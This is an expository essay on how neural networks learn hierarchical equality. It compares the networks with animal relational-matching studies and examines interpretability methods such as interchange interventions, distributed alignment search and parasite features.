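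Tong and Pehlevan acknowledge that nobody has a direct way to measure richness in a living brain. Researchers can look for neural activity that comes to represent the variables of a task, or for indirect signs of plasticity. They can also test behaviour. If pigeons are lazy learners, they should need many more training pictures when the pictures are larger or more detailed, whereas a rich learner should need about the same number. An experimenter could vary the size and number of training pictures separately, and compare how well pigeons and monkeys transfer to new pictures.

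## Training a network on hierarchical equality from scratch

A plain network learns simple equality from about 1,000 examples. Hierarchical equality is harder because the network has to compute whether the items in each of two pairs are equal and then compare the results, while the training labels give only the final answer. Choosing the weights by hand again shows the kind of solution training has to find.

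### Eight hidden units

Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a network small enough to check on paper. Each object is a single number, so the objects a, b, c and d take up four inputs. The first hidden layer has four units:

ReLU(a − b), ReLU(b − a), ReLU(c − d), ReLU(d − c).

As in the hand-set network for simple equality, the first two add up to the difference within the pair, D₁ = |a − b|. The other two add up to D₂ = |c − d|. The second hidden layer also has four units. Two of them compute ReLU(D₁ − D₂) and ReLU(D₂ − D₁), which add up to |D₁ − D₂|, while the other two pass on D₁ and D₂ unchanged. The output unit combines all four into a score:

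|D₁ − D₂| − 0.99(D₁ + D₂).

The answer is "positive" if the score is zero or less and "negative" otherwise. Suppose an apple is 0.4, a hammer 0.1, a shoe 0.8, a flower 0.5, a bottle 0.7 and a bell 0.2.

| Input | D₁ | D₂ | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| apple–apple, hammer–hammer | 0 | 0 | 0 | positive |
| shoe–flower, bottle–bell | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 − 0.792 = −0.592 | positive |
| apple–apple, shoe–flower | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 − 0.297 = 0.003 | negative |
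| shoe–flower, hammer–hammer | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 − 0.297 = 0.003 | negative |

When only one pair differs, the gap between D₁ and D₂ equals their sum, so subtracting 99% of the sum leaves a small positive remainder. When both pairs differ, the gap is smaller than the sum, usually by enough to push the score below zero. If the sign in front of 0.99 were plus instead of minus, the score would be above zero whenever either pair differed, and the network would get every different/different input wrong. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) gives a larger version for objects made of two numbers, which subtracts (1 − ε) times each difference, where ε is a small positive number.

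The small network can still go wrong when both pairs differ. If D₁ is the larger difference, the score is

0.01D₁ − 1.99D₂,

which is above zero when D₁ is more than 199 times D₂. Suppose the first pair is shoe–flower, which are 0.3 apart, and the second is an apple at 0.4 and a pear at 0.401. The score is 0.00101, so the network wrongly outputs "negative". If each object is one random number, drawn uniformly from a fixed range, this happens on about one different/different input in 150. If a larger network of the same kind adds up the differences over ten random numbers per object, it practically never happens. Geiger, Harding and Icard's own example avoids the problem because its only inputs are 0 and 1, so two different objects are always exactly 1 apart.

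Replacing 0.99 with 0.999 raises the limit from 199 to 1,999, but it also shrinks the score for a same/different input from 1% of the difference to 0.1%. If the value were exactly 1, that score would be zero, and the network would output "positive" for everything.

No other choice of weights removes the error completely because, as with simple equality, the score is continuous. Given apple–apple and shoe–flower, a small enough change to the second apple leaves the score above zero, even though the two items in each pair now differ.

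### From one hidden layer to two

To find out whether training leads to a solution, Geiger and colleagues gave networks four random vectors joined end to end. The four types of input were equally common, no input occurred twice in training, and the test used only new vectors. They first tried the design that had learned simple equality, with one hidden layer, and found that it needed nearly 100,000 examples. They then added a second hidden layer:

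h₁ = ReLU([a; b; c; d]W₁ + k₁), h₂ = ReLU(h₁W₂ + k₂), y = softmax(h₂W₃ + k₃).

Here [a; b; c; d] is the joined input and each k is a set of constants. In the main experiment, each object consisted of ten numbers and each hidden layer had 100 units.

| Hidden layers | Input vectors | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| One | random | nearly 100,000 |
| Two | random | more than 20,000 |
| Two | pretrained | upwards of 10,000 |

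The two-layer figures come from averages over 20 runs, each with new starting weights and new vectors. As with simple equality, they are for the best setting found in a wide search, so a less carefully tuned network would probably need more examples.

These networks had no built-in symbols and none of the language training that Premack thought necessary, but they learned to classify relations between relations for new objects. However, they needed a great many examples, and training supplied the correct answer after each one.

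Pretrained vectors, which reflect properties of the objects, roughly halved the number of training examples needed, to 10,000. The reduction is smaller than it looks, because that count doesn't include the pretraining. The test objects, though absent from the equality training, were presumably included in the pretraining, since otherwise their vectors would not have had the same structure.

The full task took about 20 times as many examples to learn as a single equality, though it contains only three. A likely reason is that knowing whether one pair matches doesn't help predict the answer. Even a, b and c together give no clue, because d is equally likely to match c or not. Hidden units that respond to the first pair therefore reduce the error only if other units already respond to the second, and at the start of training neither group exists. In simple equality, any unit that begins to respond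 to the match between the two objects helps immediately.

### Does the task need depth?

Geiger and colleagues added the second layer because they suspected that the first network was too shallow to find a natural way of dividing up the task. Once a learner has determined whether each pair matches, it can answer from those two results alone. A network with two hidden layers can compare the objects within each pair in one layer and compare the results in the next, as the hand-built network does.

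However, a single hidden layer can express an equally good solution. Let u be a − b and v be c − d. For any two numbers,

||u| − |v|| = |u + v| + |u − v| − |u| − |v|,

so the score of the hand-built network is equal to

|u + v| + |u − v| − 1.99(|u| + |v|).

Each of the four absolute values takes two ReLU units, so eight units in one layer produce exactly the same score as the original eight in two layers. For objects with ten numbers, a network can use eight units for each position, or 80 units altogether, and add up the ten scores. This sum is zero for same/same inputs, above zero when only one pair differs, and almost always below zero for random objects when both pairs differ. The largest one-layer networks in the experiment had 100 hidden units, enough for this solution. If depth helped, it did so by making a solution easier to find in training.

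The experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of depth, because the second layer also made the network much larger. With 100 units per layer and ten numbers per object, the total number of weights and constants rises from about 4,300 to about 14,400. A one-layer network would need about 335 hidden units to be that large, but the largest one tested had 100. Larger layers had already made simple equality faster to learn, so size may account for some of the improvement. The starting weights may also matter, because Geiger and colleagues appear to have used different software for the two designs, and the packages' default starting weights differ in size. Tong and Pehlevan found with simple equality that how much a hidden layer changes during training can greatly affect how well a network handles new objects.

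More recently, for *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter and colleagues trained deeper but much smaller networks, with 16 inputs, three hidden layers of 16 units each, and about 850 weights and biases in total. All the networks scored above 99%, so the task does not require a large network, at least when training data are plentiful.

Sutter and colleagues used a training set of 1,048,576 inputs, about 50 times as many as the two-layer network of Geiger and colleagues needed, and each network could go through it up to 20 times. The size of this set doesn't show how much data the task requires, because they wanted accurate networks to analyse and had no reason to look for the smallest sufficient training set.

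The two experiments also differ less in the number of weight updates than in the number of examples. Sutter and colleagues updated the weights once per batch of 1,024 inputs, for a total of at most 20,480 updates. Geiger and colleagues updated them after every example, so their two-layer network received a little over 20,000.

### Correct answers by other routes

High accuracy does not show that a network works out the two equalities and compares them. Consider a world with only two objects, coded as 0 and 1. The correct answer is then "positive" exactly when the four inputs contain an even number of 1s. For example, the pairs 1, 0 and 1, 0 are both "different" and contain two 1s, while 1, 1 and 1, 0 are a mixed case and contain three. If s is the sum of the four inputs, a single hidden layer is enough to compute

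s − 2ReLU(s − 1) + 2ReLU(s − 2) − 2ReLU(s − 3).

The result is 0 when s is 0, 2 or 4, and 1 when s is 1 or 3. A network with these weights gets all 16 possible inputs right without comparing a with b or c with d, and the sum does not preserve which objects were in the same pair.

This shortcut depends on every input being 0 or 1, so it would fail with random vectors. But the one-layer solution for ten-number objects works with random vectors, including new ones, and it has no separate step that compares two truth values. Half of its hidden units respond to all four objects at once. A perfect score on new objects is not enough to tell this network apart from the hand-built two-layer one.

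Scores below 100% are even harder to interpret, because the same average can result from difficulty with one type of input, such as different/different, or from a general lack of precision. On a balanced test, a network that is perfect on three of the four types and guesses on the fourth scores 87.5%, the same as a network that gets 12.5% of each type wrong.

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues write that looking at the trained weights gives no insight into whether a network uses the two-equality method. Geiger, Harding and Icard explain that a trained network is unlikely to resemble their tidy example, because gradient descent tends to spread information over overlapping sets of units instead of giving each pair its own.

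### How much data do people and animals need?

Geiger and colleagues acknowledge that their two-layer network needed far more data than people get in similar experiments. The studies they cite taught people sequence rules such as ABA with dozens to hundreds of examples. Those rules are simpler than hierarchical equality, so studies of relational matching are a closer comparison.

The chimpanzees with token training passed RMTS in as few as 32 trials. Human adults needed about 35 trials to learn to match a row of four identical shapes to another such row. Two of the baboons that learned to match pairs took 15,400 and 17,900 trials to reach 80% correct. The network's 20,000 examples are close to the totals for these two baboons and hundreds of times the number adults needed.

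Some differences between the studies make the network look slower than it is. The network starts with random weights and has to learn even that the first number of one object corresponds to the first number of the other. A baboon has seen and handled objects all its life before it first touches the screen. The chimpanzees had already been trained with tokens, and adults already have words for both relations. The baboon figures are for reaching 80% correct, while the network figure is for reaching its best performance. The network also has to judge whether two relations are equal, while a baboon only has to pick the better of two pairs.

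Other differences favour the network. It receives objects already separated, and two apples are always exactly alike, while an animal has to pick the shapes out of a scene and work out that their positions don't matter. The network is given the correct answer after every example, but the successful chimpanzees and many of the children weren't corrected during the test. The network's training inputs were also all different, so it had less chance to memorise answers than an animal that sees the same displays repeatedly.

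Selection affects both sides of the comparison. The figure of 20,000 examples is for the best setting and excludes the training that Geiger and colleagues did to find it. The baboon figures exclude the 23 baboons that failed.

With so many differences, the similar figures for baboons and the network may well be a coincidence. The gap between the network and adult humans is much wider, but it reflects more than how efficiently each learns. Adults come to their 35 trials with decades of practice at judging whether things are the same, whereas the network had no training even on simple equality before starting the harder task.

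## Reusing a network already trained on simple equality

In another experiment, Geiger and colleagues trained a network to judge whether two objects were equal, then used the same network three times on each input in the harder, hierarchical task. This equality pretraining carries over the weights of a whole network, not just the input vectors.

### The same weights, used three times

The simple equality network has hidden weights W, output weights V and constants k and q. For the hierarchical task, Geiger and colleagues arranged them as follows:

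h₁ = ReLU([a; b]W + k)

h₂ = ReLU([c; d]W + k)

h₃ = ReLU([h₁; h₂]W + k)

y = softmax(h₃V + q)

The first line runs the network on the first pair only as far as the hidden layer, which gives the hidden vector h₁. The second line does the same for the second pair. The third line feeds the two hidden vectors back into the network as if they were objects. The output layer, which previously classified pairs as "same" or "different", now gives the final answer, with "same" counting as "positive".

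This arrangement works only if a hidden vector is as long as an object. If each object has 25 numbers, W accepts 50 numbers at a time, so h₁ and h₂ must have 25 each. The 2020 version of the paper states this requirement correctly. The 2022 version states that the hidden vector must be twice as long as the input, but two vectors of 50 numbers would make 100, which W can't accept. The later statement is probably a slip, since it is the joined pair that is twice as long as the hidden vector.

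With no training on hierarchical equality, every version of the network scored above chance. The best, with 50 numbers per object, averaged 67%. Geiger and colleagues then continued training on hierarchical examples, which adjusted the shared weights. Most versions were nearly perfect after a few thousand examples, and in the 2022 version of the experiment about 2,000 were enough. The plain two-layer network needed more than 20,000. Learning simple equality first takes well over 1,000 examples, but the total is still much smaller than the plain network's.

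Pretraining the input vectors as well made little difference. In 2020 Geiger and colleagues had not found a way to make the combination help, but in 2022 it slightly improved accuracy on new objects. Networks with random vectors learned fastest on the objects used in training.

The saving has two possible sources, because the new network differs from the two-layer one in its layout as well as its starting weights. The first layer of the two-layer network receives all four objects in every unit, while the new network combines the two pairs only in the third line and trains the comparison within a pair twice on every example. The new network is also much smaller, with 1,327 weights and constants for 25-number objects, against about 20,400 in a two-layer network with 100 units per layer. Training the same layout from random weights would show how much the layout contributes. The layout alone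 would not explain the zero-shot score, because with random weights it would average about 50%.

### Why two "different" pairs are hard

An ideal equality network should score 75% on a balanced test before any hierarchical training. Suppose that every "same" pair produces one shared hidden vector, while each "different" pair produces a vector of its own. The last step compares the two pairs' vectors, h₁ and h₂. They are equal for same/same inputs, so the network correctly answers "positive". They are unequal for the other three input types, so it answers "negative", which is correct for the two mixed types but wrong for different/different. The 75% figure is derived for an idealised network and is not a measurement.

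Such a network outputs "positive" only when a = b and c = d. It has not learned that two mismatched pairs also share a relation, so it misclassifies every such input.

A very small network shows how this happens and how little has to change to correct it. Each object has three numbers, and there are three hidden units. If A is the sum of the first two numbers of object a, and B is the same sum for b, the units are

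ReLU(A − B), ReLU(B − A), ReLU(A + B).

For simple equality, the network outputs "different" if the first two units add up to more than 0.1, regardless of the third. Suppose the sums are 0.4 for an apple, 0.1 for a hammer, 0.8 for a shoe, 0.5 for a flower, 0.7 for a bottle and 0.2 for a bell.

| Input | h₁ | h₂ | Gap in last step | Answer before retraining | New score | New answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
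| apple–apple, hammer–hammer | 0, 0, 0.8 | 0, 0, 0.2 | 0 | positive | 0 | positive |
| shoe–flower, bottle–bell | 0.3, 0, 1.3 | 0.5, 0, 0.9 | 0.2 | negative (wrong) | −0.592 | positive |
| apple–apple, shoe–flower | 0, 0, 0.8 | 0.3, 0, 1.3 | 0.3 | negative | 0.003 | negative |
| shoe–flower, hammer–hammer | 0.3, 0, 1.3 | 0, 0, 0.2 | 0.3 | negative | 0.003 | negative |

The first two numbers of each hidden vector add up to the difference within that pair, D₁ or D₂. In the last step, the network compares these two differences. For shoe–flower and bottle–bell they are 0.3 and 0.5, which are not equal.

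The new score is the gap minus 0.99 times the third unit, which equals D₁ + D₂ in the last step. This is exactly the score of the eight-unit network in the previous section, and the answer is again "positive" if the score is zero or less. Only the output layer changes. A network that has learned simple equality may therefore need only a small adjustment to learn the hierarchical task, which would help explain why a few thousand examples are enough. Actual training adjusts all the weights and may find another solution.

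Before hierarchical training, the trained networks did worse than the ideal one, and they also failed on inputs other than different/different. Geiger and colleagues broke down the results for 25-number objects by input type. Accuracy began low on both positive types, and different/different remained the hardest. The best network's 67% average suggests a similar problem. If it got every mixed input right, it must have got only about 34% of the positive ones right.

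Failures on same/same inputs suggest that "same" pairs do not all share one hidden vector. They don't in the small network either, since the third number is 0.8 for apple–apple and 0.2 for hammer–hammer. This difference causes no error there because the last step doesn't use the third number. If A and B were instead the sums of all three numbers, with the six objects' values unchanged, A and B would differ by 0.6 and the network would wrongly output "negative".

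There is some reason to expect this in trained networks. The third unit is a parallel unit, like those that Tong and Pehlevan found in rich networks, and responds differently in strength to an apple pair and a hammer pair. Geiger and colleagues' networks may have developed similar units, which would make them answer "negative" too often at first. If the hidden vectors had been too alike for the last step to separate, the networks would have answered "positive" too often and failed mostly on mixed inputs.

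### What the designers decided

The main limitation is that Geiger and colleagues arranged the three uses of the network by hand, as they acknowledge. They chose which objects to pair, sent both pairs through the same weights, and sent the results through those weights again. The experiment shows that a network can reuse a learned comparison on its own hidden vectors, but not that it can discover when to do so. Treating two relations as things to compare is arguably the hardest part of Premack's task, and the researchers built that step into the layout.

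The network could get the same zero-shot score even with the wrong layout. Suppose the designers had mistakenly paired a with c and b with d. Given apple–apple and hammer–hammer, the network would receive apple–hammer twice, produce two identical hidden vectors, and correctly answer "positive". Given apple–apple and shoe–flower, it would receive apple–shoe and apple–flower, and an ideal network would correctly answer "negative". It would still fail on different/different, so it would again score 75%, although it never compared the two objects in either original pair.

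An above-chance score before hierarchical training is therefore weak evidence that the network compares two relations. The rapid rise to nearly perfect accuracy is more informative because it also requires correct answers on different/different inputs.

The layout also partly fits Marcus's argument that people can apply one operation to any item that fills a slot, because the network has two slots that accept objects first and then hidden vectors. The network learns this operation, since nothing in W initially compares one number with another, but the designers built in its repeated use. The plain two-layer network is therefore better evidence that hierarchical equality needs no built-in structure, even though it learns much more slowly.

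### The comparison with chimpanzees and crows

Geiger and colleagues see a parallel in *Crows Spontaneously Exhibit Analogical Reasoning* (Smirnova, Zorina and colleagues, 2015), where crows matched relations after practising only with single items. The chimpanzees trained with tokens had also learned something simpler first.

| | Network | Chimpanzees with tokens | Crows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier training | judge whether two objects are equal | choose one token for like pairs, another for unlike pairs | choose the card that matches a sample |
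| Test | judge whether two relations are equal | choose the pair with the same relation | choose the pair with the same relation |
| Feedback that favours the right answer | none | none | on easier trials only |
| Score | 67% at best | 81% to 91% | 78% |
| Applied the earlier skill to relations | the designers | the animals | the animals |

The chimpanzees' training was more like the network's, because they too learned to give one response to equal pairs and another to unequal ones. The crows learned to find a matching card, which requires comparing cards but not classifying a pair as "same" or "different". In a later review, *How do crows and parrots come to spontaneously perceive relations-between-relations?*, Smirnova, Obozova and colleagues suggest that success may depend critically on the kind of identity matching an animal has learned. This fits the general idea that earlier experience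 matters, but does not specifically support the idea that training on a = b is what helps.

One difficulty for that idea is a 2007 study, cited by Christie and Gentner, in which rhesus macaques failed RMTS even after experience with same–different tasks. The monkeys had roughly the network's earlier training, but nobody could connect the output of one comparison to the input of another for them. Their failure would be expected if learning equality and learning to apply it to relations are separate achievements. But the macaques may also have learned a narrower rule than the network had, so the comparison cannot distinguish these explanations.

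The chimpanzees' tokens may have given them a shared code for pairs with the same relation, which the network lacks before hierarchical training. If each pair brings its token to mind, as Thompson and colleagues propose, shoe–flower and bottle–bell are both represented by the token for "different". The network has different hidden vectors for the two pairs and classifies them as unequal. The last comparison would be easy if it used the network's outputs, which are nearly identical for the two pairs, but in the experiment it uses only the hidden vectors. This is a reason to think that a label can help even a learner that already distinguishes equal pairs from unequal ones.

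The network's errors also suggest that an animal or child who represents all "same" pairs alike but every "different" pair separately should do better with "same" samples than with "different" ones. Premack's description of children aged four and a half fits this pattern, but the four-year-olds Shivaram and colleagues tested did about equally well with both.

The scores are not directly comparable because only the animals did the choice form of the task. The network might do better at that form, since a consistent tendency to answer "negative" would matter less if it only had to pick the more similar of two hidden vectors.

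### Learning to put the parts together

Geiger and colleagues cite several methods that learn how to arrange the parts. In Kirsch, Kunze and Barber's *Modular Networks* (2018), a controller learns which of several small networks to use on each input. Chang, Gupta and colleagues' *Automatically Composing Representation Transformations as a Means for Generalization* (2019) lets a controller apply small networks in sequence, each to the previous one's output, and decide when to stop. The second kind of system could in principle learn to compare the results of two comparisons.

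To apply this to hierarchical equality, an experimenter could give the controller a trained equality network and the four objects, without indicating which objects form a pair. There are only three ways to divide four objects into two pairs, but an ideal equality network scores 75% with any of them, so the first results would not show which division was right. The controller would have to keep adjusting the equality network under each division until only the right one continued to improve. Something would also have to lead the controller to feed hidden vectors back in at all.

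Separate parts do not guarantee a useful division of labour either. Béna (2026), in a thesis on modularity in neural networks, says that the causal mechanisms linking a network's structure to its function are poorly understood. A controller might answer correctly even if it uses one small network for everything or spreads the comparison of a single pair over several.

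## Testing whether the trained network computes the two equalities

To find out whether the trained networks work out a = b and c = d or use a rival method, researchers change part of a network's internal state while it runs and check whether its answer changes as it would under each method. Test scores cannot distinguish between these methods because they all give the same answers.

### Swapping part of one state into another

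Suppose part of a trained network's state stores whether a = b. An experimenter runs the network on a source input, shoe–flower and bottle–bell, and records that part. The experimenter then runs the network on a base input, apple–apple and hammer–hammer, overwrites the same part with the recorded values and lets the network finish. The state now contains "false" for the first pair, from shoe–flower, and "true" for the second, from hammer–hammer. The network should answer "negative", even though the correct answer to each input on its own is "positive".

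This procedure is an interchange intervention. If the network uses the two-equality method, each combination of base and source has a definite predicted answer:

| Base (its own answer) | Source (its own answer) | a = b, from source | c = d, from base | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| apple–apple, hammer–hammer (positive) | shoe–flower, bottle–bell (positive) | false | true | negative |
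| apple–apple, hammer–hammer (positive) | teapot–teapot, shoe–flower (negative) | true | true | positive |
| apple–apple, bottle–bell (negative) | shoe–flower, hammer–hammer (negative) | false | false | positive |

A part of the state that holds a = b has to flip the base's answer in the first and third rows and leave it unchanged in the second. The first two units of the hand-built network do this. In the first row, for example, swapping them raises the score from 0 to 0.003, which counts as "negative". A part that held only the network's final answer would fail in all three rows, because it would carry over the source's answer.

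Interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, is the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer that the algorithm would give after the same swap:

IIA = (swaps with matching answers) / (all swaps).

An experimenter can also replace both equalities at once, taking a = b from one source and c = d from another. The experiments below balance the two answers, so guessing scores about 50%.

### Variables spread over several neurons

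The experimenter has to know which part of the state to swap. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) explains that swapping neurons assumes that a variable sits in a particular set of them, which is often not the case.

A small example shows what can go wrong. Suppose that two neurons store the differences within the pairs, D₁ = |a − b| and D₂ = |c − d|, in mixed form:

n₁ = (D₁ + D₂)/√2, n₂ = (D₁ − D₂)/√2.

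For apple–apple and hammer–hammer, both differences are 0. For shoe–flower and bottle–bell, they are 0.3 and 0.5 with the object values from the earlier examples, so n₁ is about 0.57 and n₂ is about −0.14. If the experimenter copies only n₁ into the base, the two neurons correspond to differences of 0.4 and 0.4. Both pairs then count as different, so the answer stays "positive" when it should become "negative". Copying only n₂ gives differences of −0.1 and 0.1, which no input can produce.

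Neither neuron alone represents whether a = b, but the combination (n₁ + n₂)/√2 equals D₁. Swapping the value along that direction gives differences of 0.3 and 0, which changes the answer to "negative", as predicted. This is equivalent to rotating the two neurons' axes by 45 degrees, making the swap, and rotating them back. Geiger, Wu and colleagues make the same point with a network that computes logical "and", where the required rotation is 20 degrees.

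Their method, distributed alignment search (DAS), learns the turn from data. The experimenter chooses a layer and decides how many directions, k, to give each variable. A matrix R rotates the layer's state h into new coordinates, of which the first k stand for a = b and the next k for c = d. To swap a = b, the experimenter rotates the base and source states, replaces the base's first k coordinates with the source's, rotates the result back and runs the remaining layers. If P is the operation that keeps the first k coordinates and sets the rest to zero, the new state is

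h_new = R⁻¹[P R h_source + (I − P) R h_base].

Gradient descent then adjusts R to bring the network's outputs after these swaps closer to the algorithm's. The network's weights stay fixed, so the search can only find structure already in the network, not train it to do the task.

### Perfect alignment in the first layer

Geiger, Wu and colleagues applied DAS to networks with three hidden layers of 16 or 32 neurons each. They had trained the networks on 1.92 million examples, and the networks made no errors on new random vectors. For each hypothesis about the method, they trained a rotation on 640,000 swaps, repeated the search three times and reported the best result. The two-equality hypothesis gave these IIAs:

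| Search | Size of each variable | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS, 16 neurons per layer | 1 direction | 88% | 51% | 50% |
| DAS, 16 neurons per layer | 2 directions | 97% | 54% | 50% |
| DAS, 16 neurons per layer | 8 directions | 100% | 57% | 50% |
| DAS, 32 neurons per layer | 2 directions | 93% | 63% | 49% |
| DAS, 32 neurons per layer | 4 directions | 97% | 63% | 49% |
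| DAS, 32 neurons per layer | 16 directions | 99% | 67% | 53% |
| Groups of adjacent neurons | best found | 60% | 56% | 52% |
| Neurons closest to the DAS directions | same as in DAS | 73% | 56% | 48% |

The table reports accuracy on the same swaps used to train the rotations, but a rotation of 16 coordinates has only 120 adjustable angles, too few to memorise the swaps.

The searches over whole neurons did much worse, which suggests that the equalities are spread across neurons. However, the brute-force search tried only groups of adjacent neurons, and it missed a better set that the researchers later found by replacing each DAS direction with its closest neuron. None of the searches checked every set of 16 neurons out of 32, which would take about 19 years at one second per set, so a better set might exist.

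The researchers also tested the two rival methods. For the method that computes only a = b as an intermediate step, the best first-layer IIA was 90% with 16 neurons and 99% with 32. A network that computes both equalities also computes a = b, so these high scores are not really evidence against the two-equality method. For the method that carries forward only the identity of the first object, IIA did not exceed 55% in any layer.

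The 90% figure also shows that DAS can miss a good rotation. The search for both equalities used the same number of directions and reached 100%, and many of its swaps replaced a = b alone. Its rotation should therefore have scored close to 100% on the easier hypothesis too, assuming that both searches used the same network. So a low IIA may only mean that the search failed to find a good rotation.

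In the third layer, low scores are unavoidable, whatever the network has computed. The output layer takes a weighted sum of the third layer's state, so after a swap the score for "positive" is a term from the source plus a term from the base. Let S be the source's term when its a = b is true and S′ when it is false. Let B be the base's term when its c = d is true and B′ when it is false. The correct answers require

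S + B > 0, S′ + B′ > 0, S + B′ < 0, S′ + B < 0.

The first two sums and the last two have the same total, so the four conditions cannot all hold. The same obstacle prevents a single weighted sum from computing equality. At least one of the four combinations must fail, which limits IIA to 75% on a balanced set of swaps. The drop in the third layer is therefore not evidence that the network has discarded the two equalities by then. This argument does not apply to the second layer, because another ReLU layer follows it. The low scores there may mean that the network has already begun to merge the two results.

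### Relations or stored objects?

The 100% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. The test gave each equality eight directions in a layer of 16, so the two variables together filled the layer. A layer that merely stored the two pairs side by side, with four numbers for each object, would also pass. Swapping its first eight numbers would replace apple–apple with shoe–flower, and the later layers could do all the comparing.

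Geiger, Wu and colleagues tested whether the layer simply stores the pairs of objects. They kept the rotation they had found and trained a second rotation within the directions aligned with a = b to look for the identity of the first object. If the layer simply stored the pairs, half of those directions would hold object a, and swapping them would replace only that object. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) was 50% or 51% in every version of this test, which is chance.

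The same test detected stored identities in BERT, a language model, on a task in which two sentences differ by one word, such as "taxi" and "car". DAS found directions that seemed to represent whether one word implied the other, with an IIA of 100%. But the second rotation recovered the identity of the word from those directions with an IIA of 97% to 98%, which shows that they stored the two words rather than the relation between them.

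IIA was still 97% with only two directions per equality, which is further evidence that the equality network compares the objects in each pair. If the layer just stored the pairs, replacing two of a pair's eight numbers would leave most of the old pair in place, so a mismatched pair would stay mismatched even when the objects in the source's pair were identical. The first layer must therefore have condensed the comparison into far fewer numbers than the objects take up.

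Geiger, Wu and colleagues conclude that the relations are "entirely abstracted from the entities participating in the relation". This is a stronger claim than their test supports, because they tested only for the identity of one object. The units in the hand-built network respond more strongly the more two objects differ, and trained units may do the same. If so, the directions aligned with a = b could encode how much the objects differ, or even how they differ, as well as whether they do.

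In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues found that the hidden states of a similar network retain information about the objects. They ran 1.28 million inputs through the network, ten times with new random samples, and no two inputs produced the same hidden state. Among the raw inputs, the closest two with the same pair of truth values were about half as far apart as the closest two with different truth values. They were about 1/19 as far apart in the first hidden layer and 1/45 in the third. The network therefore brings inputs with the same pair of truth values closer together, relative to those with different values, without making their hidden states identical.

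### A symbolic algorithm after a rotation

Geiger, Harding and Icard take the DAS result to show that the network implements the symbolic algorithm, the circuit of three XNOR gates. Under their definition, one first redescribes the network's states with a reversible map, called a translation, and then groups the new variables so that each group stands for one variable of the algorithm. The network implements the algorithm if intervening on the groups has the same effects as intervening on the algorithm's variables. They argue that the translation here is modest, since rotating one layer is enough.

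They also ask when such a group represents something, for instance that a and b are the same. They adopt three criteria from earlier work by Harding. The group must carry information about whether the objects are the same, the network must use that information to do the task, and the group must be able to misrepresent the objects.

Interchange interventions test whether the swapped directions carry information about a = b and whether the later layers use it. If either condition failed, the network's answers would not change as predicted.

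Misrepresentation is harder to establish. Given two nearly identical objects, such as the earlier apple and pear, the network may enter the state it normally enters for two identical ones, and then give the wrong final answer. It seems to have misrepresented the apple and the pear as the same, but it can also be described as running a different algorithm, which first checks whether two objects are nearly the same. That description fits the network better, and under it the network makes no mistake.

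We can therefore count the state as a mistake only if we prefer the simpler algorithm despite its worse fit. Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest that we might do so because a larger system treats the answer as an error and tends to correct it, or because the simpler algorithm is more useful for prediction. The first reason is somewhat persuasive here, because the answer would be wrong according to the training labels and gradient descent would make it less likely.

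### Maps that do the work themselves

DAS uses rotations, but the definition of implementation doesn't require them. Sutter, Minder and colleagues prove that the definition becomes trivial without some restriction on the maps allowed. If a network solves a task and a few further assumptions hold, then for any algorithm that gives the same answers, some reversible map aligns the network with it perfectly. The main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different hidden states, that each layer has some state leading to each answer, and that the network is large enough to contain the algorithm's variables.

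The proof works because an unrestricted map can act like a lookup table. Since each input has its own hidden state, the map can assign each mixture of base and source a state that makes the network give the algorithm's answer. The perfect IIA then comes from the map's complexity.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues used hierarchical equality to test whether such maps can be learned in practice. They compared rotations with RevNets, which are reversible neural networks, on their small three-layer networks. They trained each map on 1.28 million swaps and tested it on 10,000 others.

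On trained networks, the rotations again did much worse in the third layer, while a ten-layer RevNet reached nearly perfect IIA in all three layers. On untrained networks with random weights, the most complex RevNet reached an IIA of more than 80% in the first layer, in the best of five runs. Those networks had not learned to compare anything, so the RevNet must have done much of the comparison itself.

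For the first-object method, however, IIA stayed near 50% even with RevNets, although the theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists for a network that meets its assumptions. A RevNet trained on only 1,000 swaps matched over 99% of them, but with the full training set it never exceeded 55%, even on the swaps it had trained on. The researchers conclude that the map the theorem describes is too complicated for a RevNet of this size. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite this difficulty as a sign of how contrived the maps are, and say that even multilayer reversible networks could not learn them. This is true for the first-object method, but RevNets easily learned to align the two equalities.

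Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem and keep their definition as a minimal one. They describe a circuit that computes a = b in one place and computes the final answer directly from all four objects in another. It has no step for c = d, and its value for a = b isn't used to compute the answer. A reversible map can still turn it into the circuit of three XNOR gates, because c = d is true exactly when a = b and the final answer have the same truth value. By their definition, the circuit they describe therefore implements the symbolic algorithm.

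They add that implementation in this minimal sense may explain very little, and that a good explanation should also predict what a system will do in new situations. Suppose a child has solved the task with shapes and faces, and can tell an upward arrow from a downward one. If the child uses the three-step algorithm, we should expect the child to succeed with arrows too. Failure would suggest that the child's intermediate state represented sameness only among certain things.

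### Spurious features from linear maps

Restricting DAS to linear maps avoids the lookup table, but linear maps can also give misleading results. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) begins with a thought experiment that adds one neuron to a language model. The neuron records whether the subject of a sentence is a man or a woman, but it has no outgoing connections, so the model behaves exactly as before. Another direction in the same layer controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. A linear map can combine the added neuron with that direction into a single coordinate. Swapping this coordinate from a sentence about a woman into one about a man can then make the verb plural, as if the model used gender to choose the verb's number.

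They call the combined coordinate a parasite feature. It combines a direction that separates the inputs with one that changes the output, although the model itself does not connect the two.

The researchers then found parasite features in real language models. Their maps rotated the state, then applied an arbitrary reversible linear map, which can stretch and skew as well as turn, to two of the coordinates. In Pythia-1b, swapping the subject's gender strongly affected the verb's number. With rotations alone, the effect was weaker and less consistent.

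Their second case is more worrying because researchers had seriously proposed the feature. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one from the units to the tens, and a language model might do the same. Sutter, Yao and colleagues did not find a variable for the carried one in Llama 3.1 8B with rotations, but they did with the more flexible maps. They then removed the two directions they had found with the map. The model's accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.12% after they removed two random directions. The model evidently did not depend on the directions they had found, unless other parts of it compensated for the loss, as sometimes happens in language models.

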